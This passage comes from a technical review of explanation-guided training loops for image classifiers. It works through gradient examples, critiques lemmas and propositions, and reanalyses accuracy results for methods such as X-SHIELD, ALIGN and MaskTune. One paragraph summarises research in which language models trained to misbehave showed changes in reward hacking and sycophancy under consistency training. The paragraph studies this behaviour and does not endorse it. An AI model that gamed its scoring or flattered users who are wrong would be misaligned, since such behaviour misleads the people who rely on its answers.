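The true cause's weight affects only $z$, so the penalty contributes 0.01766 to its derivative. The shortcut's weight affects both totals, so the penalty contributes 0.01766 − 0.02944 = −0.01178. The cross-entropy adds −0.01799 to each derivative, bringing them to about −0.0003 for the true cause and −0.030 for the shortcut. The step therefore raises the shortcut's weight by 0.030 and the true cause's by only 0.0003.

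The outputs move closer together when the weight on the shortcut rises, which raises the masked output, or when the weight on the true cause falls, which lowers the full output. The cross-entropy raises the weight on the true cause, and here the two effects on that weight almost cancel. In general, the weight on the true cause changes by $(1-p)(1-p\,w_c)$, so it rises only while $w_c$ is below $1/p$, or about 1.02 in this case. If it had started at 2, the same step would have lowered it.

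Hide-most training instead hides the shortcut and trains the model to output the correct label. The masked output is $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, so the derivative for the true cause is 0.731 − 1 = −0.269 and its weight rises by 0.269. The shortcut's weight doesn't change because its input is now 0.

| Training | Change in shortcut | Change in true cause | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.018 | +0.018 | 0 |
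| Hide-least | +0.030 | +0.0003 | +0.029 |
| Hide-least with the two-way penalty of X-SHIELD | +0.046 | −0.029 | +0.075 |
| Hide-most | 0 | +0.269 | −0.269 |

Hide-least training can entrench a shortcut while both measures of faithfulness improve. If training continues until the shortcut has a weight of 5 and the true cause still has a weight of about 1, the explanation "the shortcut mattered most" scores better on both comprehensiveness, which rises from 0.251 to 0.266, and sufficiency, which falls from 0.029 to 0.004. But on an input where the shortcut points the wrong way ($x_s = -1$), the probability of the correct label drops from 0.119 to 0.018.

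Hide-most training increases the true cause's weight but does not remove the shortcut. The model gets the misleading input right only once that weight has passed 3, which takes about 190 steps in this example with a learning rate of 0.1.

### If the shortcut starts out weaker

If the starting weights are swapped, so that the shortcut has 1 and the true cause has 3, the two features exchange results. Hide-least training, which was harmful before, now helps because it raises the true cause by 0.030 and almost stops the growth of the shortcut. Hide-most training, which was helpful before, now hides the true cause and raises the shortcut by 0.269.

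The loop switches between correcting the model and entrenching it where the two weights are equal, and even a small lead on either side grows. If the true cause has a weight of 1 and the shortcut 1.1, one hide-least step widens the shortcut's lead by 0.14. If the shortcut has 0.9, the true cause's lead grows by the same amount. Both changes are larger than the 0.029 in the original example, because a less confident model has larger gradients. Training that masks from the first batch, as saliency guided training does, may therefore turn a small chance difference in the initial weights into a lasting preference.

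There is some reason to expect a model to rely more on the shortcut than on the object's own features. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues point out that training tends to settle on simple solutions, and that the colour of grass is usually simpler to learn than the features of a cow. If they are right, hide-least training is riskiest on the datasets where people worry about shortcuts.

### ALIGN's lemmas and the mask they assume

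In the two-feature model, we know in advance which feature is the shortcut. The theory behind ALIGN relies on similar knowledge. Hong and colleagues use the mask $M$ to split each image into an object, $M \odot x$, and a background, $(1-M)\odot x$. They then compare three classifiers, where $f_1$ may use the whole image, $f_2$ uses the whole object and nothing else, and $f_3$ uses only part of the object.

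Lemma 1 concerns two images with the same object and different backgrounds, and states that the output of $f_2$ changes less between them than the output of $f_1$. This is close to the definition of $f_2$. Lemma 2 bounds the change in mean squared error between the training domain $S$ and a new domain $T$. When the average squared label is the same in both, the bound is

$$\big|\text{MSE}_T(f) - \text{MSE}_S(f)\big| \le 4\,\big|\mathbb{E}_T[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_S[f(x)]\big|$$

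Lemma 2 is false as stated. Let half the images show cows (label 1) and half camels (label 0). In training, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, and in the new domain the backgrounds are swapped. A classifier that outputs 1 for grass and 0 for sand has an average output of one half in both domains, so the bound is 0, but the classifier's error rises from 0 to 1. The mistake in the proof is to bound the change in the average of $y f(x)$ by the change in the average of $f(x)$, because the relation between label and output can reverse without changing the average output.

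The lemma's intended conclusion about $f_2$ still holds if the objects and their relation to the labels are the same in both domains. A classifier that uses only the object then has the same error in each. That error need not be small, since a classifier that always outputs one half also has the same error in both domains.

Lemma 3 shows that if no prediction changes by more than $\epsilon$ between the domains, the cross-entropy loss changes by at most $\epsilon$ divided by the smallest probability the classifier assigns. The bound is therefore loose for a confident model.

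Lemma 4 gives a reason not to make a mask too small. Within the training domain, the best predictor based on the whole object has no more error than the best predictor based on part of it, because extra information cannot make an ideal predictor worse. But the same argument applies to the background: if the grass carries information about the label that the visible animal does not, the best predictor in the training domain uses the grass too.

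This is a problem for applying the lemmas to ALIGN. The lemmas describe the value of a mask that already separates object from background, but ALIGN must learn its mask from the training domain, where the background may be useful. Its penalty on kept pixels might lead it to keep a compact animal rather than a wide field, but also a small hospital tag rather than a hand. Hong and colleagues asked four volunteers to compare the learned masks with those of the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose system for outlining objects, and reported 149 wins and 115 losses for the learned masks. That modest preference is some evidence that the masks look sensible, but a mask can be preferred to a poor one without separating the object from its background.

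Training a masker and a classifier together can also entrench a poor explanation. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) analyses systems in which a masker selects part of the input and the classifier receives only that part. If the masker starts with a poor selection, the classifier learns to use it. A better selection then produces a higher loss because the classifier has not been trained on it, so training does not push the masker to change.

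This happens because of the shape of the loss. If the masker chooses selection A with probability $\pi$ and selection B otherwise, the average loss for a fixed classifier is a straight line in $\pi$. Refitting the classifier at every $\pi$ gives the minimum of many such lines, which is a concave curve with its low points at the ends. Gradient descent moves towards the end that is downhill from the starting point, even if the other end is lower. ALIGN is less exposed to this than the systems in the paper because its classifier trains on full images, which include the regions that the masker leaves out.

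### MaskTune's propositions

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues write that MaskTune hides the first clues "whether they are spurious or not", so they don't assume that the mask covers the shortcut. They expect a network with more clues to perform better when some are missing, and they support this with two propositions.

Proposition 1 assumes that training always returns the least complex model with zero training loss. Under this assumption, if the models from before and after the masking both fit the training data, the later model is at least as complex as the earlier one. This is because the later model was already available in the first round, so training would have returned it then if it were less complex.

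That proof does not use the highlighted features, so it would work just as well for a random mask. "At least as complex" also allows for a model that has not changed, and a more complex model is not necessarily more accurate on new data. For example, if ordinary training had produced a model that recognises the cow, a second model that had also learned the grass would satisfy the proposition too.

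Proposition 2 is more informative. It concerns linear models with more features than training examples, where many sets of weights fit the data perfectly and training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. One model uses a feature $s$ and the remaining features $z$, and another uses only $z$. Let $\hat w$ be the first model's weight on $s$, and let $\beta$ be the smallest weights that predict $s$ from $z$ in the training data. The algebra in the proof gives

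$$f_{\text{with } s}(z,s) - f_{\text{without } s}(z) = \hat w\,(s - \beta^\top z)$$

The two models agree only when $s$ has the value expected from the other features. If $s$ stands for grass and $z$ describes the animal, the models' predictions differ for a cow on sand. A system that answers only when its models agree would then abstain.

This is a reasonable argument for abstaining on unfamiliar inputs, but not for trusting either model. The formula is the same if $s$ is the cow and $z$ contains the grass. The models also agree whenever the training pattern holds, even if both rely on shortcuts. MaskTune fine-tunes a nonlinear network and multiplies probabilities, so the result applies to it only by analogy.

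An experiment with two planted patches is consistent with the idea that a network moves to its next-strongest feature when its strongest is masked. Both patches indicated the digit's class in training but were misleading in testing. Ordinary training reached 18.6% accuracy, and one round of MaskTune reached 24.7%. A second round that kept the earlier masks and added new ones raised accuracy to 97.0%. When Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues instead applied each round's mask to the original images, two rounds reached only 30.7%, presumably because the network could again use a patch that was no longer masked.

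### The comparison with self-training

A similar kind of feedback occurs in self-training, where a model labels unlabelled examples and then trains on those labels, known as pseudo-labels. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call overfitting to wrong pseudo-labels "confirmation bias". With 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, their basic pseudo-labelling method had an error of 11.40%. Training on blends of two images and their labels, which makes a network less confident, reduced the error to 7.16%.

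Even with blending, the error was 32.10% when only 500 images were labelled. A batch of 100 images contained about one correct label, so the model was learning almost entirely from its own predictions. Arazo and colleagues then required a minimum number of labelled images in every batch, which reduced the bias.

Self-training depends on its starting point, as the two-feature model does. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey, describes a theorem that, for one family of data distributions, self-training gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error if there is enough unlabelled data and the initial error is below a fixed constant. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) prove a result about a linear model that learns from labelled data in which a shortcut predicts the label, then trains itself on unlabelled data in which the shortcut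 is random. The loss is $e^{-|t|}$, where $t$ is the model's score, so training rewards confident predictions in either direction.

Suppose the true cause gives a score of 3 and the random shortcut adds or subtracts 1. The average loss is $(e^{-2}+e^{-4})/2 = 0.077$, compared with $e^{-3} = 0.050$ without the shortcut, so training reduces the shortcut's weight. If the true cause gives a score of 0, the same shortcut lowers the loss from 1 to 0.37 by making the model confident without evidence, so training increases the shortcut's weight. Chen and colleagues show that a low average loss is not enough to prevent this. Very confident predictions have almost no gradient, so when most predictions are very confident, a few uncertain examples can increase the shortcut's weight.

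Their main theorem therefore requires well-separated classes and a starting classifier that is fairly accurate on the unlabelled data and does not rely too heavily on the shortcut. Under these conditions, self-training shrinks the shortcut's weight towards zero. In an experiment with coloured digits, a slightly stronger link between colour and digit in the labelled images made self-training harmful. When colour matched the digit in 95% of those images, self-training raised accuracy on randomly coloured data from 82% to 91%. At 97%, it lowered accuracy from 72% to 67%.

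Language models have the same problem when they train on questions without known answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that samples several answers, treats the most common one as correct and rewards the model for giving it. If that answer is wrong, each update makes it more common. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong pseudo-labels as the main cause of collapse in this kind of training.

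### Where the likeness fails

Explanation loops for classifiers normally keep training on the true labels. In hide-least training, the cross-entropy term uses the labels, and only the KL term trains the model on its own output.

This makes a large difference when some training examples contradict the shortcut. If the weights are again 3 and 1, but the shortcut is −1 while the true cause and the label remain 1, the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.119. The KL term widens the gap between the weights, raising the shortcut's weight by 0.033 and lowering the true cause's by 0.105. But the label term lowers the shortcut's weight by 0.881 and raises the true cause's by the same amount. Overall, the gap shrinks by 1.62, enough to offset about 55 of the original examples. At these weights, if the shortcut fails in 2% of the training data, its lead over the true cause is therefore likely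 to shrink despite the loop.

If a shortcut always predicts the correct label in training, like a hospital tag that appears on every positive X-ray and no others, the labels cannot reveal it. An explanation loop is at a disadvantage here compared with the self-training that Chen and colleagues studied, where the shortcut was not correlated with the label in the unlabelled data.

Masking can break that link artificially, but only for the features it hides. When Ismail and colleagues replace a low-ranked feature with random values, the KL term discourages reliance on it, much as random colours do in the unlabelled digits. This helps if the shortcut is among the low-ranked features. Hide-most training breaks the link for the top-ranked features instead. Ordinary self-training has no real counterpart to this, because it never trains a model to predict without the features it relies on most.

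A correct theorem about a loop may not explain what the loop does in practice. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained language models to misbehave, then trained them to give consistent answers across samples or versions of a prompt. They proved that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increases a bad behaviour if the score and the behaviour are positively correlated, and reduces it if they are negatively correlated. In most of their experiments the two were barely correlated, yet the behaviour often changed substantially.

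Africa and Mani attribute most of the change to training on the model's own outputs, regardless of which output the method selects. Training on a single unselected answer reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 70% of runs. Most methods that selected or revised answers increased sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), but training on a single unselected answer did not. Reliance on planted shortcuts in restaurant reviews fell in 50% of 173 runs, no more often than chance.

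## Comparisons with ordinary training: does accuracy rise?

The most common test of an explanation loop is to train a network with and without the loop, then compare accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Accuracy usually rises, by about one to three percentage points on average. But this test can't detect whether the loop has entrenched the network's reliance on shortcuts, because the held-out data contain the same shortcuts. The explanations also may not have caused the rise, since most loops change something else too, such as the size of the network or the number of images it trains on.

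### Labels made from saliency maps

Gu and colleagues softened the training labels according to how similar the maps for different classes were. They trained two small convolutional networks, ResNet-14 and ResNet-8, on CIFAR-10 and ran every experiment five times. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Training | ResNet-14 | ResNet-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.26 ± 0.33 | 87.95 ± 0.32 |
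| Labels softened evenly | 90.52 ± 0.12 | 88.14 ± 0.16 |
| Labels from maps, shares shuffled | 90.91 ± 0.16 | 88.22 ± 0.05 |
| Labels from Grad-CAM maps | 91.21 ± 0.07 | 88.70 ± 0.18 |

The gains of 0.95 points on the larger network and 0.75 on the smaller one are small, but too large to be explained by variation between runs. The shuffled version, which removes the information about which classes resemble each other, still produced gains of 0.65 and 0.27 points respectively. The content of the maps therefore accounts for about a third of the gain on the larger network and nearly two thirds on the smaller one.

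Another result suggests that the content of the explanations matters. Gu and colleagues tried four saliency methods and found that accuracy was higher with methods whose maps differed more between classes, according to an earlier ranking. With Grad-CAM, the loop did about as well as learning from a larger network. ResNet-14 reached 91.21% accuracy with the loop and between 91.14% and 91.42% with five methods of copying a 26-layer teacher. On handwritten digits, the loop reduced a fully connected network's error from 1.39% to 1.10%, while the best of three standard ways to prevent overfitting reduced it to 1.18%.

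This is good evidence that saliency maps contain usable information about classes. It says little about masks, because the method does not use them.

### A second network that learns the maps

Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACTX*, reported larger gains from a loop that adds a second network. They first trained a network in the ordinary way, then explained its output for the correct class of each training image with SHAP, a method that estimates a feature's contribution by adding it to many combinations of the other features. They froze this network and trained a second one to compress each image into 512 numbers from which a decoder can redraw the SHAP map. A final classifier uses these numbers and the frozen network's output. The loss is the final classifier's cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times the error in the redrawn map.

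The experiments used three networks of very different strength and three sets of small photographs: CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which have 10 classes each, and CIFAR-100, which has 100. Each cell shows accuracy with ordinary training, then with IMPACTX.

| Dataset | LeNet-5 | MobileNet | EfficientNet-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.96 → 70.65 | 94.63 → 96.27 | 98.06 → 98.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.23 → 39.49 | 76.72 → 79.37 | 87.88 → 89.06 |
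| STL-10 | 52.59 → 55.86 | 91.07 → 95.79 | 98.76 → 99.00 |

Accuracy rose in all nine cases, by an average of 2.2 points. The smallest gain, 0.24 points, is about 19 more correctly classified images out of the 8,000 in the STL-10 test set. Apicella and colleagues do not state how many times they trained each network or how much the results varied, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

The larger gains have a more serious problem, because they may not come entirely from the maps. IMPACTX adds a second network with the same architecture as the first, apart from its last layers. This roughly doubles the size of the model, and the new half is trained on the labels as well as the maps. The natural control is the same pair of networks with $\lambda$ set to zero, which would remove the maps and keep everything else. Apicella and colleagues searched values of $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 1.4 and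 compared the result only with the first network alone and with two other methods. One of those, an earlier design of their own that also attached a branch based on SHAP, gained at most 0.40 points. This shows that an extra branch does not guarantee a large gain, but not how much of IMPACTX's gain comes from the maps.

### Hiding the regions that matter most

*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a loop called SS-CA (subset-selected counterfactual augmentation), a form of hide-most training. The program divides an image into regions and picks a rival class from those the network ranks highest after the correct one, such as a coot for a picture of a goose. It then builds the mask one region at a time, giving priority to regions that shift the network towards the rival when hidden and support the correct class when shown alone.

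The program then fills the masked regions with a mixture of blurred, low-detail and average-colour versions of the same image. It keeps the masked image for training only if the mask reduces the network's margin for the correct class without changing its prediction. The network trains on the original and masked images with the original labels, and the masked images have a weight of 0.03 in the loss. Training takes about 1.5 times as long as usual.

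Chen and colleagues compared SS-CA with ordinary training on three networks and three datasets: ImageNet, a 100-class subset of it, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and smaller images. Accuracy rose by 1.41 to 5.70 percentage points in eight of the nine settings. It fell from 79.01% to 78.93% for ResNet-101 on the full ImageNet. Chen and colleagues report averages over "multiple runs" but give neither the number of runs nor the spread.

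The 5.70-point gain came with CLIP, a network pretrained on pictures with captions. Chen and colleagues froze CLIP and trained only a linear layer on top of it, so the loop could change how that layer weighted CLIP's features but not the features themselves. They used a learning rate of one millionth, which is low for a new layer, so ordinary training may have ended before reaching its best accuracy.

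CLIP is also the network on which they tested the parts of the method separately. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | ImageNet-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.50 | 73.31 | 71.44 |
| Grad-CAM masks | 90.04 | 72.78 | 71.57 |
| Grad-CAM masks aimed at a rival class | 89.14 | 72.93 | 71.80 |
| Region-search masks | 90.41 | 73.65 | 71.78 |
| Region-search masks aimed at a rival class | 91.14 | 74.24 | 72.35 |
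| The same, with the mixed filling | 92.74 | 76.53 | 77.14 |

The choice of explanation seems to matter. Grad-CAM masks lowered accuracy in three of six cases, while masks from the region search raised it every time. But on ImageNet the best masks added only 0.91 points, and changing what filled the holes added another 4.79 points. The filling also contributed more than the masks on TinyImageNet, and about as much as the masks on ImageNet-100.

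The comparison doesn't include masks of random regions with the mixed filling, so it can't show whether the search is still worth doing once the filling is good. The mixed filling may simply be a good form of data augmentation (training on altered copies of images). Chen and colleagues also chose their settings by CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-100 and mention no separate images for this purpose, which could inflate the new method's accuracy there.

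Accuracy rose on all 18 tests with artistic renditions and sketches of the same classes, by 0.31 to 18.04 points. CLIP again gained the most, with the layer trained on ImageNet. The filling again accounted for most of that gain, 14.90 of the 18.04 points.

### Learning by Self-Explaining

Stammer and colleagues gave both versions of each model the same number of training steps and averaged the results over five runs. They also varied the amount of training data. For the digits and chest X-rays, the critic had to predict the class from the learner's pixel maps. For the other two datasets, they used the variant with logical rules and retrained only the part of the model that turns concepts into classes.

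| Dataset and number of training examples | Smallest set | Middle set | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (1,200; 3,000; 60,000) | 89.83 → 91.59 | 93.83 → 94.31 | 98.70 → 98.03 |
| Chest X-rays (1,600; 4,000; 78,000) | 58.68 → 61.16 | 58.49 → 61.77 | 60.86 → 63.41 |
| Drawn scenes of objects (180; 450; 9,000) | 91.40 → 94.51 | 96.81 → 97.34 | 99.00 → 99.08 |
| Birds (100; 150; 300) | 83.57 → 84.49 | 87.14 → 93.05 | 93.13 → 96.33 |

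Accuracy rose in 11 of 12 cases, and the average gain was larger on the two reduced sets (2.07 and 2.55 points) than on the full ones (1.29). In the one exception, the full set of digits, the error rate rose by about half, from 1.30% to 1.97%.

The benefit also shrank or reversed when data were very scarce. With 300 digit images the gain was 0.34 points, and with 30 bird images accuracy fell from 66.02% to 63.82%. Stammer and colleagues suggest that the critic picked bad rules for the birds and the loop then trained the learner to follow them, which would be a small case of entrenchment.

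A control experiment replaced the critic with one that guessed at random. With 150 birds, this removed almost the whole gain, leaving accuracy at 87.24%. With 3,000 digits, accuracy dropped to 93.06%, below ordinary training. The extra training steps alone therefore do not explain the improvement. However, this control randomises only the feedback on the explanations, not the explanations themselves.

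In a single run, the variant that answers questions about pictures reached 85.73% accuracy, compared with 85.05% for ordinary fine-tuning. Its critic was a pretrained language model, which could bring in knowledge that the learner did not have.

For the drawn scenes, the held-out images in the table contained the same shortcut as the training images. The model with ordinary training scored 99.00% on them but only 85.96% on clean images, which lack the shortcut. Stammer and colleagues therefore tested clean images separately, in two setups. In the first, neither the learner nor the critic saw clean images in training. In the second, the critic received clean images but the learner did not, and the ordinary model was also trained on those clean images.

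| Shortcut in the training data | No clean images in training | Some clean images in training |
|---|---|---|
| Grey square beside the digit | 63.52 → 78.99 | 86.88 → 88.43 |
| Drawn scenes | 85.96 → 90.90 | 91.23 → 95.64 |
| Colour of the digit | 59.34 → 57.62 | 87.24 → 46.01 |

The 15-point gain on the grey squares shows that a loop can reduce reliance on a shortcut without outside information. The result on the drawn scenes is less certain, because accuracy varied by more than four points between runs in the version without clean images. For the squares, the critic's clean images came from the test set, and Stammer and colleagues do not say whether they excluded those images when measuring accuracy.

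On coloured digits, the learner trained in the loop ended up 41 points less accurate than the ordinary model. Stammer and colleagues explain that a pixel map marks the digit's strokes whether the network is using their colour or their shape, so the critic cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one. The ordinary model could learn directly from the clean images that colour was unreliable, while the learner had access to those images only through the critic's feedback on its maps.

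The explanations improved even where accuracy did not. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the usual measures, got better on all four datasets in the first table. On the full set of digits, where the loop lowered accuracy, comprehensiveness rose from 1.34 to 16.49 and sufficiency (lower is better) fell from 23.11 to −0.21.

One result suggests that some of this may be an artefact. A simple linear model could identify the class of a chest X-ray from its map alone 99.92% of the time, compared with 74.87% for maps produced after ordinary training. The learner, given the full training set, classified only 63.41% of the X-rays correctly. Computing a map requires the correct label, so training most likely made the maps encode that label. A critic can therefore do very well on these maps even if the learner has found no better evidence in the image.

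### Older methods in newer comparisons

In each of these studies, the researchers who invented a method also tested it, which is a source of bias. They usually reran older methods for comparison, which provides a partial check. Hong and colleagues compared ALIGN with saliency guided training, the hide-least method of Ismail and colleagues. They used ResNet-18 on two benchmarks, VLCS (four collections of photographs with five shared classes) and Terra Incognita (animal photographs from four locations). For the accuracies below, they trained and tested a separate network on each collection or location.

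| Dataset | Ordinary | Saliency guided | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.35 | 86.64 | 86.91 |
| LabelMe | 80.80 | 79.54 | 80.23 |
| Caltech101 | 99.73 | 99.52 | 99.98 |
| SUN09 | 80.87 | 79.23 | 82.54 |
| Location 38 | 77.89 | 77.87 | 83.62 |
| Location 43 | 76.35 | 74.73 | 72.47 |
| Location 46 | 72.69 | 71.59 | 77.27 |
| Location 100 | 88.47 | 86.41 | 90.54 |

ALIGN beat ordinary training on six of the eight datasets, with an average gain of 1.4 points. Saliency guided training scored lower than ordinary training on seven, although by only 0.02 points on one of them. Its average loss was 0.8 points.

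These differences are hard to interpret individually. Hong and colleagues don't report the number of runs or the spread of their results. They held back a fifth of the images for testing, or about 550 per location for Terra Incognita. An accuracy near 80% on 550 images has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

The direction of the results is more informative. If a method had no effect and each dataset were a coin toss, it would score below ordinary training on at least seven of eight datasets, as saliency guided training did, about 4% of the time. It would score above ordinary training on at least six, as ALIGN did, about 14% of the time. By this rough measure, the evidence that saliency guided training lowers accuracy is stronger than the evidence that ALIGN raises it, though ALIGN's changes are larger.

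Saliency guided training may have been run with poor settings. Hong and colleagues tuned ALIGN's weights by cross-validation but do not report how many pixels saliency guided training hid, a number that Ismail and colleagues chose separately for each dataset. The table also gives one competing method the same four scores on VOC2007 as on SUN09, apparently a copying error.

The same experiments help separate the effect of ALIGN's masks from that of its blended images. Without the term that matches heat maps to masks, ALIGN scores exactly the same as a competitor, DRE, from which Hong and colleagues borrowed the blending. That version was no more accurate on average than ordinary training (a difference of 0.01 points), so ALIGN's average gain appears only when it uses the masks.

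In the SS-CA experiments, two older methods of training on masks or other guidance from heat maps also had little effect. They changed accuracy by between −0.11 and +0.49 points across 18 comparisons, while SS-CA gained 2.8 points on average. Newer methods may be better, but independent replication matters more here than another benchmark, because the only large gains came from the method that the researchers designed and tuned themselves.

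### Whether further rounds help

If one round of training on explanations improves a model, repeating it might improve the model again. Apicella and colleagues describe a version of IMPACTX that would recompute the maps throughout training and ideally create a "positive feedback loop", but they did not run it because it would take too much computation. Chen and colleagues varied the number of training rounds in SS-CA and found that 30 worked best. But each extra round also adds ordinary training, so this result does not isolate the effect of repeating the explanations.

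The most direct evidence comes from tabular data rather than images. In *Streamlining models with explanations in the learning loop*, Lomuscio, Bajardi and colleagues (2023) trained a small network with one hidden layer, computed SHAP scores for every example, and multiplied each input value by the size of its score. Because they had scaled the data so that zero meant an average or uninformative value, this moved unimportant values towards that baseline. They then trained a new network on the altered data and repeated the process for up to four rounds.

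Accuracy did not improve. It barely fell on the cancer and kidney disease datasets, but fell further as the rounds went on for heart risk and student performance. The explanations became simpler over the same rounds. By the fourth, the heart-risk network gave weight to only about four of its 15 features. Lomuscio and colleagues wanted simpler explanations and expected to lose some accuracy in getting them. But choosing one fixed set of features for the whole dataset, without repeated rounds, gave comparable accuracy.

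They also tried a single round that kept only the 3 to 20 top-scoring features of each example and replaced the rest with neutral values. This preserved accuracy better, with a clear loss only on the student data.

These losses are consistent with a loop that adds no outside knowledge. Each round discards whatever was unimportant to the previous network, so later networks have little chance to recover it. MaskTune's second round, which helped greatly on digits with two planted patches, differs because it hid the features that the network relied on most.

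Lomuscio and colleagues trained a new network in each round and left the original unchanged, so the experiment does not show what repeated rounds would do to a single network. They also multiplied the test data by SHAP scores, so classifying a new patient with the fourth-round network requires the original network and the three in between, each with its own explanation of that patient's data.

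## Comparisons with random and substitute masks: is it the explanation that helps?

Ordinary training is a weak control for a training loop that hides parts of its input. The network in such a loop sees more varied images, learns to give similar answers when parts are missing, and often processes each image twice. Any of these could raise accuracy even if the loop hid parts at random. A random-mask control keeps all of them and changes only which features are hidden, so the difference in accuracy between the two versions measures what the explanation contributes.

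### What the control has to match

The control should fill the gaps with the same values as the loop, get as many tuning attempts, and hide a comparable amount of the input. *Mask What Matters* (2026) trains video models on driving scenes, masking the background more heavily than the foreground but matching the overall masking rate of its random baselines. (Its saliency maps come from movement in the video, not from a model's predictions.) But equal areas can hold unequal amounts of information. The lowest-ranked tenth of a photograph of an animal may be all sky, while a random tenth will sometimes include the animal's head. Each method can therefore reasonably use its own best masking rate, provided both can choose from the same rates.

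Random hiding itself changes how much a model relies on each feature. In the two-feature model with a weight of 3 on the shortcut and 1 on the true cause, one step of hide-least training widened the gap by 0.029. If a coin toss decides which feature to hide and the loss stays the same, one step narrows the gap by 0.111 on average. The narrowing comes from steps that hide the shortcut, which raise the true cause's weight by 0.216 and lower the shortcut's by 0.035. If the true cause had started ahead, random hiding would have narrowed its lead by the same amount. In this model, random hiding therefore spreads reliance across the features instead of concentrating it as hide-least training does.

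### X-SHIELD's accuracy

Sevillano and colleagues ran this control for X-SHIELD, their hide-least method. They trained EfficientNet-B2 and EfficientNetV2-S on seven image datasets. The table gives test accuracy in percent for six of the datasets. "Explanation" means X-SHIELD and "random" means R-SHIELD, which hides random squares.

| Dataset | B2: ordinary | B2: explanation | B2: random | V2-S: ordinary | V2-S: explanation | V2-S: random |
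|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.64 | 97.59 | 97.60 | 97.36 | 98.15 | 98.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.68 | 86.11 | 86.53 | 86.78 | 88.18 | 88.09 |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 90.62 | 91.06 | 90.94 | 90.46 | 90.78 | 90.91 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 93.90 | 95.31 | 95.18 | 93.94 | 95.07 | 95.03 |
| Flowers | 90.76 | 92.47 | 92.54 | 92.44 | 94.21 | 94.02 |
| Pets | 90.32 | 91.28 | 90.81 | 92.59 | 93.35 | 92.48 |

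X-SHIELD beat ordinary training in 13 of 14 settings, counting ImageNet. But for the six datasets in the table, Sevillano and colleagues trained X-SHIELD at about eight hiding rates and reported only the best result. They don't mention using validation images to choose the rate, and appear to have chosen it by accuracy on the test images.

This makes the count of 13 much weaker evidence. Suppose that hiding squares had no effect, and that Sevillano and colleagues trained one ordinary network per setting. The best of eight masked networks would still beat the ordinary one eight times out of nine, or in about 11 of the 12 settings. The average gain in the table, 0.92 points, is better evidence. But if accuracy varies between runs by about 0.3 points, as Gu and colleagues found for ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the best of eight runs with identical settings would beat a typical one by about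 0.4 points, which would account for nearly half of the gain. On ImageNet, where the computation required limited X-SHIELD to one rate, it gained 1.02 points with the larger network. For the smaller network, one table in the paper gives a gain of 0.43 points and another gives 0.20.

Sevillano and colleagues published the accuracy at every rate for an earlier version of the method, which hid squares only at random. The best of five rates beat ordinary training in all 12 settings, by 0.75 points on average. But only 39 of the 60 masked networks beat their ordinary counterparts, and the average over all 60 was 0.04 points below ordinary training. Some of the high rates lowered accuracy substantially, so that average understates how well the method can work. At a fixed rate of 2%, the average gain was 0.48 points.

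The comparison between X-SHIELD and R-SHIELD largely avoids this problem, because Sevillano and colleagues report both methods at their best rate. R-SHIELD gained 0.81 points on average, or 88% of X-SHIELD's 0.92. They write that X-SHIELD won in 7 of 12 settings, although their figures show 8. Their statistical test put the probability that X-SHIELD is better at 0.895, short of the 0.95 they required, and they concluded that the two methods perform similarly.

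X-SHIELD's small average advantage comes entirely from the pet photographs. Over the other ten settings, the differences add up to −0.03 points. In the two pet settings, X-SHIELD did best when it hid 27% and 15% of the squares (27% is above the range Sevillano and colleagues list), while R-SHIELD did best at 12% and 3%. Perhaps these photographs contain a lot of background that can be identified from gradients as safe to hide. But the larger of the two pet differences, 0.87 points, is about 32 test images, so a second set of similar photographs would be a useful check.

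On ImageNet, X-SHIELD and R-SHIELD scored the same with the larger network and differed by 0.04 points with the smaller one. The paper lists R-SHIELD's hiding rate there as zero, probably by mistake. If the zero is right, hiding nothing worked as well as X-SHIELD.

TranSpread's *From opaque to accountable* (2026), a press release about X-SHIELD, reports that the method adds roughly 31% to training time. R-SHIELD also needs a second pass through the network, but it can skip computing the gradients that X-SHIELD uses to rank the squares. In these results, the ranking improves accuracy by about a tenth of a point.

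Random masks have also beaten better-informed ones. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), models that reason about images did better when trained with random masks than with masks aimed at meaningful content. The paper suggests as a reason that random masks hide enough information to matter without removing a whole block of it. It also examined 30 questions from each of three datasets that only the model trained with random masks answered correctly, and found that the other model's errors were mostly in perceiving the image. These masks did not come from explanations of the model's answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about explanation loops. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues ran a random-mask control for MaskTune, a method that hides the most important features.

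### Five measures of X-SHIELD's explanations

Since accuracy did not separate the two methods, Sevillano and colleagues recommend X-SHIELD for its explanations. They judged these with five measures from *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models*, an earlier paper by the same group (Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera, 2022). The explanations come from LIME, which approximates the network's output $f$ near each image with a linear model $g$. LIME is a sensible choice because X-SHIELD trains on gradients and might have improved only its own gradient maps.

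Local concordance is the agreement between $g$ and the network on the original image:

$$\text{local concordance} = 1 - \frac{\lVert f(x) - g(x)\rVert}{C}$$

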